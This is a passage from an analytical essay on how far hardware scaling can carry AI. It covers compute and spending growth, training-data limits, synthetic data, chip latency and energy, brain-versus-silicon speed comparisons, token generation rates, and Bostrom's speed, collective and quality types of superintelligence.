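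Epoch AI argued in 2024 that investors might spend much more. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so a system that could replace many of them would justify spending trillions on hardware. That argument works best for a system that is already strong, because the owner of a weak general system would have to persuade investors to pay for the hardware before the system could do the work that would repay them.

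If spending stopped growing and a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computing power each year, the next tenfold increase would take almost nine years. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that as much progress as in the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years.

### Why bigger models need more text

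The Chinchilla recipe calls for text to grow in step with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model trained on D tokens has D/20 parameters. At six operations per parameter for every token, the training compute is

C = 0.3 × D²

so the text needed grows with the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute calls for ten times the text.

By this formula, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 41 trillion tokens and one of 2 × 10²⁹ needs about 820 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates (range 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion) and expected it to grow by only half by 2030. Much of that text is also poor. The FineWeb team discarded about 85% of its tokens while building a large public collection of web text.

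| Training material | Tokens | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of the indexed web | 75 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| The same, read three times | 225 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
| The whole indexed web | 500 trillion | 7.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Three times the whole indexed web | 1,500 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁹ |

The first row is only about three times Grok 4's total. A developer who used only well-filtered web text, without repeating any, would run short of text before power or chips. In practice the limit is looser, because companies also license private text and a growing part of training is reinforcement learning, which uses problems and checkers instead of new text.

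The last row follows Epoch AI's estimate that images, video and audio could triple the supply. The internet holds around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and Epoch AI counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens. The number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 290, which is one reason Epoch AI's data estimate spans more than three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also questioned how much pictures would help with reasoning.

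### Repeated and synthetic text

The simplest way to stretch a limited supply of text is to train on it several times. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI scaling, judges that three passes over the same text are about as useful as one pass over three times as much text. Because compute grows with the square of the data, tripling the effective supply allows a training run with nine times the compute. More passes eventually stop helping, because a model has little left to learn from a sentence it has seen many times.

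Synthetic text could extend the supply of data further, but it would require more compute. Epoch AI considered a developer who uses an existing model to write training text for a new one with ten times the compute. The new model would need text better than the existing model's ordinary output. Epoch AI had earlier found that letting a model reason step by step, with ten times the inference compute, improved its output about as much as ten times the training compute, so the developer could train the new model on this better output. Writing the text would take about as much compute as the training itself. The total would therefore double, which uses up about a third of an order of magnitude of compute.

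This was a calculation in 2024, and nobody had yet shown that it worked for the main training run of a leading model. The new model may also learn the old one's mistakes, and quality may get worse over repeated rounds. Automatic checkers reduce this risk in mathematics and programming.

A result from January 2026 suggests that checks on model-generated training data can sometimes be surprisingly loose. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, describes how his team made such data for coding agents. They picked a random function in a working program and told a model that there was a bug somewhere after it, although there usually wasn't. The model then made some other improvement, such as handling a missed case. A second attempt started from a written description of the first, and the team checked how much the two sets of changes overlapped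 instead of running tests. After a couple of GPU-days of training on data made this way from one private codebase, a model with 32 billion parameters matched or beat the model that had produced the data, at least on that codebase.

The method produces a lot of training data from one program, so a shortage of human-written examples need not limit every skill. But it taught a narrow skill to a fairly small model with help from a capable teacher, which a developer at the frontier doesn't have.

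*Will scaling work*, an essay written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, gives a much bleaker estimate. The sceptic says that the available data falls short by a factor of 100,000, and that repetition, images and better algorithms offer only one-off gains while the need for data grows exponentially. Under the square law, 100,000 times the data goes with ten billion times the compute, so the sceptic is assuming a goal about ten tenfold increases in compute away. If strong general AI is that far off, hardware will not reach it in the foreseeable future, even with enough text. If it is only two or three tenfold increases away, the shortage of text is a serious problem that companies can partly solve by spending money.

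### Communication delay and heat

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point. Training programs process text in batches. The chips can work on all the text in a batch at once, but the program has to update the model's parameters before starting the next batch. Within a batch, each layer of the network must wait for the layer before it. Chips also need time to exchange results at each layer, up to about 400 microseconds in one of Epoch AI's examples.

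A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on 820 trillion tokens, in batches of 60 million, has about 14 million batches. Finishing in 100 days leaves 0.63 seconds for each. If the model has 600 layers, the delays alone take 0.24 seconds per batch. The run is still possible, but a much larger one would have more layers, more batches and less time for each. Larger batches help only until the extra text hardly improves the update.

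Moving data may make larger training runs inefficient well before it makes them impossible. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI paper, runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP become inefficient on current hardware because the chips spend more time moving data than calculating. That threshold is only 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4 and a tenth of the 2030 estimate. Bigger batches and faster connections between chips would raise it.

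The energy efficiency of transistors will also reach a limit, but not by 2030. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is known as Landauer's limit. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, over 200 million times as much. A single operation erases many bits and real circuits need a safety margin, so engineers can close only part of that gap. The slow rate of improvement matters more for now. Energy efficiency rose 28% a year between 2010 and 2024, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes more than nine years.

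### An illustration with 2.6 steps

Going from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is a 400-fold increase, or 2.6 tenfold steps. If each step cuts reducible loss by 30%, reducible loss would fall to about 40% of its present value. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it extends the Chinchilla formula far beyond the training runs it was fitted to and assumes that the training text grows 20-fold along with the model.

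The same formula shows what happens if the amount of text stays fixed and the developer puts all the extra compute into a larger model.

| | Text grows 20-fold | Text stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla constants | 40% of reducible loss left | 74% left |
| Corrected constants | 34% left | 53% left |

With the original constants, a shortage of text would prevent more than half of the possible gain. Even an infinitely large model would still have about 70% of the reducible loss. With the corrected constants, the shortage matters less because limited text accounts for less of the remaining loss. Neither row allows for repeated or synthetic text, which would put the result somewhere between the two columns.

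Whether 2.6 steps could make a weak system strong depends on how reductions in loss translate into ability. In chess, 2.6 steps at the historical rate would add about 630 Elo points, slightly less than the gap between an average player and a professional. If general ability behaves like chess, the remaining hardware should bring a mediocre system most of the way to professional level, but the gain would be far smaller than the gap between a beginner and a champion.

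The starting point is uncertain too, because Grok 4 dates from July 2025. If the largest run grew fivefold in the following year without anyone announcing it, the remaining factor is 80, or 1.9 steps, instead of 400.

How long the steps take depends almost entirely on the growth rate.

| Yearly growth in training compute | When a run reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 5 times, the rate since 2020 | spring 2029 |
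| 4 times, the rate in Epoch AI's 2024 study | late 2029 |
| 2.5 times, the current growth in chip supply | early 2032 |
| 1.3 times, with no growth in spending | about 2048 |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is still reasonable, but it requires training runs to grow faster than the supply of chips for several more years.

### Brian Chau's forecast

In 2023, soon after GPT-4 appeared, Brian Chau began a three-part series arguing that machine learning was about to slow down. In the first part, on hardware, he wrote that most of the gains had come from moving the same arithmetic onto chips that do many operations at once, and from hand-written instructions for those chips. He compared the old arrangement to using a nuclear power station to light a giant torch, then shining the torch on solar panels. Removing the torch is an enormous improvement, but engineers can make it only once.

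Chau also thought cost was about to become a barrier. He cited an estimate that a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train, and one with ten trillion about $30 billion. Compute and cost both rise a hundredfold because the training text grows tenfold along with the parameters. The larger run would have taken a million of Nvidia's A100 chips over two years.

Chau concluded that progress was slowing or about to slow, that economic forecasts should assume abilities close to those of 2023, and that AGI had less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2043. It is too early to judge the AGI prediction, but the assumption about abilities has failed. METR's time horizon grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone. The expensive hardware has also been built. New Carlisle cost slightly more than Chau's $30 billion and has the computing power of over 2 million A100s, so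 it could finish his two-year run in less than a year.

Chau was right that money would become a central constraint, but he wrongly inferred that nobody would pay a very large bill. He also judged the future of hardware mainly by whether the old sources of improvement would run out, and gave little weight to possible new ones.

### Tim Dettmers and Dan Fu

Dettmers made a more technical case in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). A chip has to move data to where it calculates, which takes more time and energy as the distance grows. Smaller transistors shrink arithmetic units much faster than they shrink memory, so most of a modern chip's area already goes to memory. A manufacturer could easily build a chip with far more arithmetic units, but they would sit idle for lack of data.

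Dettmers argues that GPUs stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018. In his view, later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as high-bandwidth memory and the successive moves to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expected gains from better arrangements of chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. Steady progress has always needed exponentially more compute, and better chips used to supply much of it at little extra cost. He argues that without better chips, companies must pay exponentially more, and he expected scaling to last one or two more years.

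Dan Fu, who works on AI hardware and software at Together AI and the University of California, San Diego, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), summarizing his essay, reports that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed, and inference often less than 10%. Fu added that the models of the day had trained on old hardware, so they did not yet reflect clusters of more than 100,000 new chips. The two men debated the question in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

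Fu's reserves are real but not very large when counted in tenfold steps. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would multiply useful compute by five. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* claims that 4-bit training runs 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit training, though NVIDIA sells chips and so has an interest in the claim. Together these gains give a factor of 9.5, just under one step, but no real cluster reaches 100% utilisation. Reaching the roughly 40% that Llama 3.1 achieved would give a combined factor of about 3.8, or 0.6 of a step. Dettmers's point is that neither gain can be repeated.

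Events since then have favoured Fu on timing. Developers have started to use the 4-bit format, and SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* describes a DeepSeek model whose released version mixes 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell hardware, and that Nvidia's chief executive expected 400,000 more GPUs to follow. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Hardware has therefore improved at running agents by more than its arithmetic speed suggests. Dettmers could reply that these are the last of the rack-level gains he expected, and his deadline runs until the end of 2027.

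Dettmers's hardware argument does not fully support the claim in his title. He defines AGI as a system that can do everything people can, including physical work, and much of his confidence comes from the cost of collecting data for robots. A system that did only mental tasks at expert level would not meet his definition, but it would be strong in the sense used here. Companies could also keep buying more chips for a while even if chips stopped improving.

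### Why efficiency has to keep doubling

Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, explains how progress can continue for years despite diminishing returns. Scaling laws relate loss to the amount of calculation, which he calls logical compute, and leave out the time and energy needed to perform it. In his notation,

energy used = logical compute / efficiency

If efficiency stays the same, each further tenfold step takes ten times the energy. Lu concludes that steady progress depends on repeatedly doubling efficiency through better chips, software or algorithms.

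Suppose a developer has the same supply of electricity every year and trains each new model from scratch in a year. With the Chinchilla exponent, and enough text, the results after ten years would be:

| Efficiency doubles | Compute for one run after ten years | Reducible loss left |
|---|---|---|
| never | no change | 100% |
| every 2.8 years | 12 times | 68% |
| every 2 years | 32 times | 59% |
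| every year | 1,024 times | 34% |

Lu's own formula is more optimistic because it counts all the compute used since the starting date. That would be appropriate for a developer who could keep improving one model for a decade. Even with no doublings, his formula gives 11 times the compute after ten years, whereas a developer who starts over each year has no more than before.

The second row shows the rate at which AI chips improved in energy efficiency from 2010 to 2024. If chips kept improving at that rate and electricity use did not grow, removing a third of the reducible loss would take ten years. By most estimates, algorithms have improved faster than chips have, and they could supply the doublings in the last row, but a developer who relies on them is no longer relying on hardware alone.

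## Comparing the speed of silicon with the speed of brains

Extra hardware can also make a finished system run faster, as in Vinge's thought experiment about speeding up a dog's mind. People who expect machines to think a million times faster than humans usually get that figure by comparing the speed of transistors with the speed of neurons.

### Neurons and transistors

The best-known version of the comparison comes from a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while processors can exchange signals as light at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times as fast.

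Slow signals limit the size of a brain. If any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, a brain can be no larger than about a tenth of a cubic metre, but an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet.

Slow neurons also limit how many sequential steps a brain can perform in a given time, which neuroscientists call the hundred-step rule. If neurons fire about a hundred times a second, anything a person does in a second can involve only about a hundred steps that each depend on the last. To illustrate the contrast with computers, Yudkowsky imagined a conversation that began 150,000 years ago and never stopped. At one remark every five seconds, it would now contain about 10¹² remarks, while a 2013 processor could perform 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day.

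The figure for neurons is uncertain. *Ultrafast spikes carry supra-kilohertz signals in the cerebellum* (Hewitt, 2014) describes nerve fibres that fire more than 1,500 times a second, which would cut Bostrom's ratio to about 1.3 million. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 2 times a second, but the average is the wrong number for this comparison because a neuron that rarely fires can still respond quickly.

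A newer version of the argument allows for neurons being more complicated than transistors. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, supposes that a transistor must switch 1,000 times in a row to do the work of one neural spike. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then do the work of a million spikes a second, 10,000 times as many as a neuron that fires 100 times a second.

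This calculation covers only the longest chain of steps. It assumes that the machine has enough transistors working in parallel, all wired for the purpose, and it leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the figure to illustrate what physics allows, not to forecast the speed of any machine someone might buy.

### Why clock speed is not thinking speed

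In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil objects that almost nothing useful happens in one tick of a chip's clock. His example is Nvidia's A100, which runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second. Fetching a number from the nearest store of memory takes about 30 cycles, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a neural network, combines a layer's inputs with its parameters and takes the chip at least 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 cycles. The chip uses most of its arithmetic units only when the multiplication is large enough to last about 100 microseconds.

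A large language model might have 100 layers with two multiplications each, and each multiplication has to wait for the one before. The time for one token is then

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

and the model writes 50 tokens a second. Each token has taken 28 million clock cycles. A chip that looks ten million times faster than a neuron thus produces tokens more slowly than Bostrom's neuron can fire.

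A token is a bigger unit of work than a spike, so this comparison understates the chip's speed. If one matrix multiplication corresponds roughly to one step in the brain, the chip takes 10,000 steps a second, which is 50 times the neuron's top rate. Nobody knows whether the two kinds of step accomplish similar amounts of work. But they are a closer match than a spike and a clock cycle, because the brain uses a vast number of synapses (the connections between neurons) at once in each step. A chip has far fewer arithmetic units than the brain has synapses, so it has to reuse them and fetch new numbers from memory each time.

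Yudkowsky thinks serial speed should still be a great advantage, because a fast serial machine can do parallel steps in turn, but a slow parallel machine cannot speed up a long chain of dependent steps. He concludes, in a passage quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, that a good enough builder could make general intelligence with fewer total operations per second than a brain uses. Jacob Cannell, the engineer who wrote that reply, answers that a purely serial processor wastes nearly all its circuitry. In one cycle, a chip with 100 billion transistors can execute either a single instruction or many thousands of multiplications.

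The history of AI supports Cannell on this point, since recent progress has come from highly parallel networks running on highly parallel chips. Yudkowsky's point still holds for tasks that require many steps in sequence, such as arithmetic with large numbers, at which people are very slow.

### How much the brain computes

Another way to compare speeds is to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do a brain's work. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of making this estimate.

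The method Carlsmith trusted most adds up the computation done by the brain's parts. For example, 10¹⁴ synapses each receiving one spike a second, at ten operations per spike, would perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. With a tenth as many spikes and one operation per spike, the total would be 10¹³. With ten times as many synapses and 100 operations per spike, it would be 10¹⁷. He found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ plausible, and thought the reasons for going lower were stronger than those for going higher.

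A second method starts from brain functions that computers can already imitate, such as some of those of the retina or visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. He gave this less weight because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does, and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

The third method derives an upper limit from the brain's power use, which is about 20 watts. If every operation erases at least one bit, Landauer's limit allows the brain no more than about 7 × 10²¹ operations a second. The fourth method, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, is based on how much information the brain moves around internally. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* used this approach and estimated that the brain outperformed the supercomputers of the time by less than a factor of ten.

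Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹. He is a philosopher by training, and he warned that neuroscientists have no consensus. Tim Dettmers, whose doubts about chips appeared in the previous section, once argued for a much higher figure, citing discoveries that the brain's connections themselves process information, which he thought raised its computing power by several orders of magnitude (Dettmers 2015).

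An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Going by arithmetic alone, one chip could run the equivalent of a brain at 100 times human speed if the brain needs 10¹³ operations a second, at human speed if it needs 10¹⁵, and at a hundredth of human speed if it needs 10¹⁷. So even Carlsmith's preferred range leaves the speed uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

Simulating a brain takes memory as well as arithmetic. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the researcher Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to recompute the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

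### Is the brain already near the limit?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that brains are slow because a computer's energy use rises in proportion to how often its parts switch. A device with as many synapses as the brain, built as efficiently, would use about 10 watts at the brain's top rate of around 1,000 steps a second, 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second, and 10 megawatts at a billion. Packed into a skull, the fastest version would be hotter than the surface of the sun.

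Cannell also argues that the brain could not do the same work on much less energy. By his estimate, reliable signals along the brain's wiring must take about 1 watt, and the synapses' calculations another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain uses around 10 watts, which would put it within roughly a factor of ten of the physical limit for a conventional computer of its size. With a fixed supply of energy, a larger memory has to run more slowly. Cannell thinks evolution favored a large, slow memory because it makes a mind more capable.

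Yudkowsky estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell replies that closing that gap would leave less energy for each synaptic operation than a reliable conventional circuit needs. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* sides with Yudkowsky. Some of the disagreement is over wording, and Cannell has accepted that he should specify conventional computation, which excludes reversible computers, a mostly theoretical kind that avoids erasing bits. A more important objection, from other critics, is that nobody has shown that thinking requires all the synaptic activity Cannell counts. If most of that activity is noise or duplication, a machine could do the same thinking with far fewer operations.

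Even if Cannell is right about the brain, a data centre is not limited to the volume of a skull or to 10 watts. By his figures, a thousandfold speed-up would take 10 kilowatts, about as much as 14 H100s, but nobody has built hardware that efficient. He estimates that a GPU would use 3 kilojoules per step just to read the connections of a brain-sized network from memory, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps a second. Running that network a thousand times faster would take 300 megawatts, over a quarter of the power of the New Carlisle data centre. The practical obstacle to speed today is therefore the energy needed to move data, and the thermodynamic argument has little bearing on that.

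### What limits tokens per second

The same obstacle slows down language models. To write a token, the chip must read every parameter the model uses for that token. Cannell describes a high-end GPU that holds about 100 gigabytes, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and reads about 10¹² numbers a second from memory. Suppose it runs a model with 100 billion parameters, stored in one byte each. Reading them takes a tenth of a second, so the model writes 10 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes only 0.0002 seconds, and the arithmetic units are idle the rest of the time.

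Companies fill the idle time by serving many users together. Once the chip has fetched a parameter, it can use it for everyone's next token. With 500 users, the arithmetic takes about as long as the reading, and the cost per token is about a five-hundredth of what a single user would pay. (In practice the chip also has to store and read each user's earlier text, which reduces the saving.)

This does not speed up the text for a single user. To do that, the owner has to divide the model among more chips, so that each one reads a smaller share. But the chips must combine their results before the next multiplication can start. If each exchange took 20 microseconds (an invented figure) and the model needed 200 exchanges per token, the exchanges alone would take 4 milliseconds per token.

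| Chips | Reading time per token | Exchange time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 ms | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 ms | 4 ms | 71 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1 ms | 4 ms | 200 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 ms | 4 ms | 244 | 41 |

The first tenfold increase in chips makes the model seven times faster and raises the cost per token only slightly. The last tenfold increase makes it 22% faster and multiplies the cost per token by eight.

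A smaller model is faster because it has fewer parameters to read and usually fewer layers. Erdil gives this as the reason GPT-3.5 responded faster than GPT-4. A mixture-of-experts design also increases speed, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. One of DeepSeek's models uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Shrinking a weak general system to gain speed would probably make it weaker still.

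### Reading is much faster than writing

A model has to write tokens one after another, but it can read a prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all already there. In 2026, Epoch AI measured how long OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took to start replying to prompts of different lengths. It turned reasoning off and asked for a one-word answer, so for long prompts most of the delay was reading time. Its fitted curves give the following times for a prompt of 850,000 tokens. The last column assumes a person reads 250 words a minute.

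| Model | Time to first word | Tokens read per second | Multiple of human reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 s | 74,000 | 13,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 s | 56,000 | 10,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 s | 42,000 | 7,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 s | 31,000 | 5,600 |

These figures are slight underestimates because the delay includes network traffic and waiting in a queue. A person would need over 40 hours to read a prompt of this length. But the test did not check whether the models understood the prompt, and they had no opportunity to stop and think, as a careful human reader does.

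Reading can also slow down as the text grows. In many designs, each token draws on all the tokens before it, so the total work grows with the square of the length. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an extra 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds to a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds to one of a million. The Claude models showed almost no such slowdown. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic uses a different design for long texts. Such a design would also suit a system that has to keep a long record of its own work.

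People are faster than the models only in very short exchanges. A person reacts to a simple signal in about 0.2 seconds, according to *Neurotechnology Numbers Worth Knowing*. Based on Epoch AI's curves, even an almost empty prompt would take Claude Sonnet 5 about half a second and Astra about a second and a half.

Erdil's estimate that a model writes 50 tokens a second applies to chips of the A100 and H100 generation that a company keeps efficiently busy. His figures also imply a rough upper limit for the same hardware. If every multiplication took the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the 200 needed for each token would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model would write about 1,100 tokens a second. Reaching that speed would require using many more chips, leaving most of their arithmetic units idle, and having the chips exchange results almost instantly.

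### From tokens to human speed

At three quarters of a word per token, 50 tokens a second is about 38 words a second. The table compares both writing speeds with ordinary human rates. The texting speed comes from *Neurotechnology Numbers Worth Knowing*, and the other two are common round figures.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Model at 50 tokens a second | Model at 1,100 tokens a second |
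|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 50 | 45 times as fast | 990 times |
| Speaking | 150 | 15 times | 330 times |
| Silent reading | 250 | 9 times | 200 times |

People do much of their thinking without words, which the usual comparison with speech leaves out. Speech is the usual choice because a model's chain of thought resembles a person talking through a problem. Kasparov considered only about two moves a second against Deep Blue, and he still won some of the games. He could recognise a promising position at a glance, without describing it to himself, so counting his words or moves would miss nearly all of that work.

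Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, tried to measure human speed without relying on words. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. One example is Twenty Questions, a game in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Twenty good questions can pick out one item from about a million. If the first player can think of any of those items within a few seconds, the choice carries 20 bits in that time.

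Critics object that this counts only deliberate choices. A person who walks across a room while talking is also keeping their balance, controlling dozens of muscles and recognising objects, and a robot's computer would have to do all of this too. The result also depends on the counting method. *Neurotechnology Numbers Worth Knowing* gives about 4 bits a second for texting and 50 for speech. People speak only about three times as many words a second as they text, so the figure for speech must either include more than the words or treat them as less predictable.

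A model's output can also be measured in bits per second. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to 2.8 bits per token, so 50 tokens a second carry about 140 bits a second, 14 times Zheng and Meister's figure. This is close to the factor of 15 for speech, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because the same method gives about 9 bits a second for ordinary speech. Both comparisons measure how fast words are produced.

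The time to finish a task is a better measure because it includes wordless thought on one side and wasted tokens on the other. If a person needs time T for a job, and a model needs n tokens at v tokens a second, then

speed advantage = T × v / n

At 50 tokens a second, a model writes 180,000 tokens in an hour. If it needs 30,000 tokens for a job that takes a person an hour, it finishes six times as fast. If it tries several wrong approaches and needs 300,000, the person finishes first. A weak general system would often need the extra tokens, so its speed in tokens per second would make it look much faster than it is.

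The number of tokens a model needs can change more than the speed of the hardware does. At 50 tokens a second, one copy of o4-mini would have taken ten days to reach its FrontierMath score, while GPT-5.2, which needed far fewer tokens, would have taken 28 hours. But GPT-5.2 is a better model, so this isn't a speed-up at fixed ability. The formula also leaves out time the model spends waiting for other programs or people.

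Some commenters on Erdil's post expected that any AI able to match people at a task would also do it much faster. Erdil pointed out that chess is a counterexample. In 1997, programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only if they had far more time. A general system could likewise begin with expert ability but work more slowly than a human. Extra hardware would then have to make up the difference in speed before it gave the system any advantage.

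### How fast one copy could run

Going from 50 to 1,100 tokens a second would make one copy of the model 22 times faster without changing its parameters or its answers. A cheaper method uses the fact that a large model can read tokens faster than it can write them. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one parallel pass, keeps the correct ones and replaces the first mistake. If the small model proposes four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being right, each pass yields about 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. The time spent running the small model reduces the gain. With the right checking rule, the quality of the text stays the same.

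Much higher speeds would need different chips. One commenter, an engineer who works on hardware for running AI models, proposed giving every parameter its own multiplier, as every synapse in a brain does its own work, so that the hardware would never have to fetch parameters from distant memory. The commenter calculated that a model with 175 billion parameters would need about 310,000 times the silicon in one H100. At ten clock cycles per step and 200 steps per token, it could generate almost 900,000 tokens a second, over 250,000 times the speed of speech.

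Erdil called the idea speculative. A chip with a multiplier for each of 10¹⁵ connections, about as many as some estimates give for the brain, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes several microseconds to cross it, so the whole chip could not run on one clock faster than about 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer replied that the parts would not need a common clock, because each group of chips would handle one layer and pass its results to the next over optical links. This answers the objection about the clock, but signals would still take time to travel between groups.

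Cost is a more serious objection. One such machine, running a model the size of GPT-3, would need silicon equivalent to nearly half of New Carlisle. The engineer did not expect anyone to build it, because the same silicon earns far more serving many users slowly.

For a model of fixed ability on GPUs like those in Erdil's example, a reasonable upper estimate of the speed-up is about 20 times without a small drafting model. Chips that keep parameters closer to the arithmetic might reach perhaps a few thousand times the speed of speech, but this is a guess between two calculations, not a measurement. Clock speeds will contribute little, since Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that serial processors had hardly become faster since 2004. A buyer who wants still more speed must buy hardware designed for one kind of network, and may have to replace it when a better kind appears.

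## Estimating what speed and copies are worth

The owner of a finished system can run it faster and run as many copies as the chips allow. Neither makes the individual copies smarter, so a forecaster has to work out when a weak system, sped up or copied many times, could do the work of a strong one.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three ways for a machine to outdo people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually build the other two, but that they would differ in what they could do directly. For example, an office building full of hack writers probably can't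 write *In Search of Lost Time*, although one genius can.

Running a weak general system faster does not make it a speed superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition starts from a mind that already matches a human one. Collective superintelligence is more promising, since its members can be quite limited. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's ideas on a mailing list, where Damien Sullivan argued that collective superintelligences already existed. A company can build a Boeing 747 even though no single person fully understands one. Sullivan attributed this to literacy, reliable contracts and prices, which let ordinary people cooperate on such projects.

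In the same debate, Vinge repeated that faster human minds would be only weakly superhuman, since "the participants would not become much greater within themselves." The economist Robin Hanson doubted that speed drives progress at all. He argued that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that it had not accelerated much more over a century in which computers became vastly faster. Finney replied that computers might not have been powerful enough yet to make a difference.

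### Whether speed counts as intelligence

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers treated an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence as logically independent, though he thought they would work well together. He defined a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse, a standard that Vinge's dog would not come close to meeting at any speed.

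Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, argued in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that members of a simulated society would not notice a speed-up if their surroundings sped up with them. If only their minds ran faster, the world around them would seem to slow down. To a dog whose mind ran at a million times normal speed, a ball thrown for two seconds would seem to stay in the air for 23 days, so the dog would have plenty of time but very little new experience to learn from.

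Speed can still pass for intelligence in tasks that a mind can do without waiting for the world, as Braun's fixed chess network showed when extra search took it from average strength to above Carlsen's record. Other tasks give speed much less to work with. A commenter on the online essay *Why AI may not foom* used the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. In the worst case, doubling the hardware lets a computer handle about one more city, so a thousandfold speed-up would add about ten. (Approximate methods do much better, but someone has to find them.)

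In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone could understand. On his view, universal explainers can differ only in speed and memory, so a weak general AI that is universal needs only better hardware to match any mind. Speeding up a dog's mind would not have this effect, because a dog is not a universal explainer.

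But "in principle" allows any amount of time. A patient person with a pencil could carry out the arithmetic of a language model with 70 billion parameters, though at one operation a second each token would take about 4,400 years. The person could do this without understanding the result, just as Bostrom's trained dogs could run a program without understanding it. Deutsch's claim is about understanding, not arithmetic, and nobody has a test for universality in his sense. A forecaster therefore can't use the claim to tell whether a particular weak system could eventually understand what a person can, or would stay as limited as a dog however fast it ran.

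### The dog's thousand years

Extra time produces insight only in a mind that can sometimes make progress, recognize it, and keep the result. Suppose a discovery takes ten successive steps. A mind gets one try a day, and each try at a step has a 10% chance of success.

| The mind | Normal speed | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| keeps each step once it succeeds | 100 days | 9 seconds |
| starts again from the first step after any failure | 30 million years | 30 years |
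| has no chance at one of the steps | never | never |

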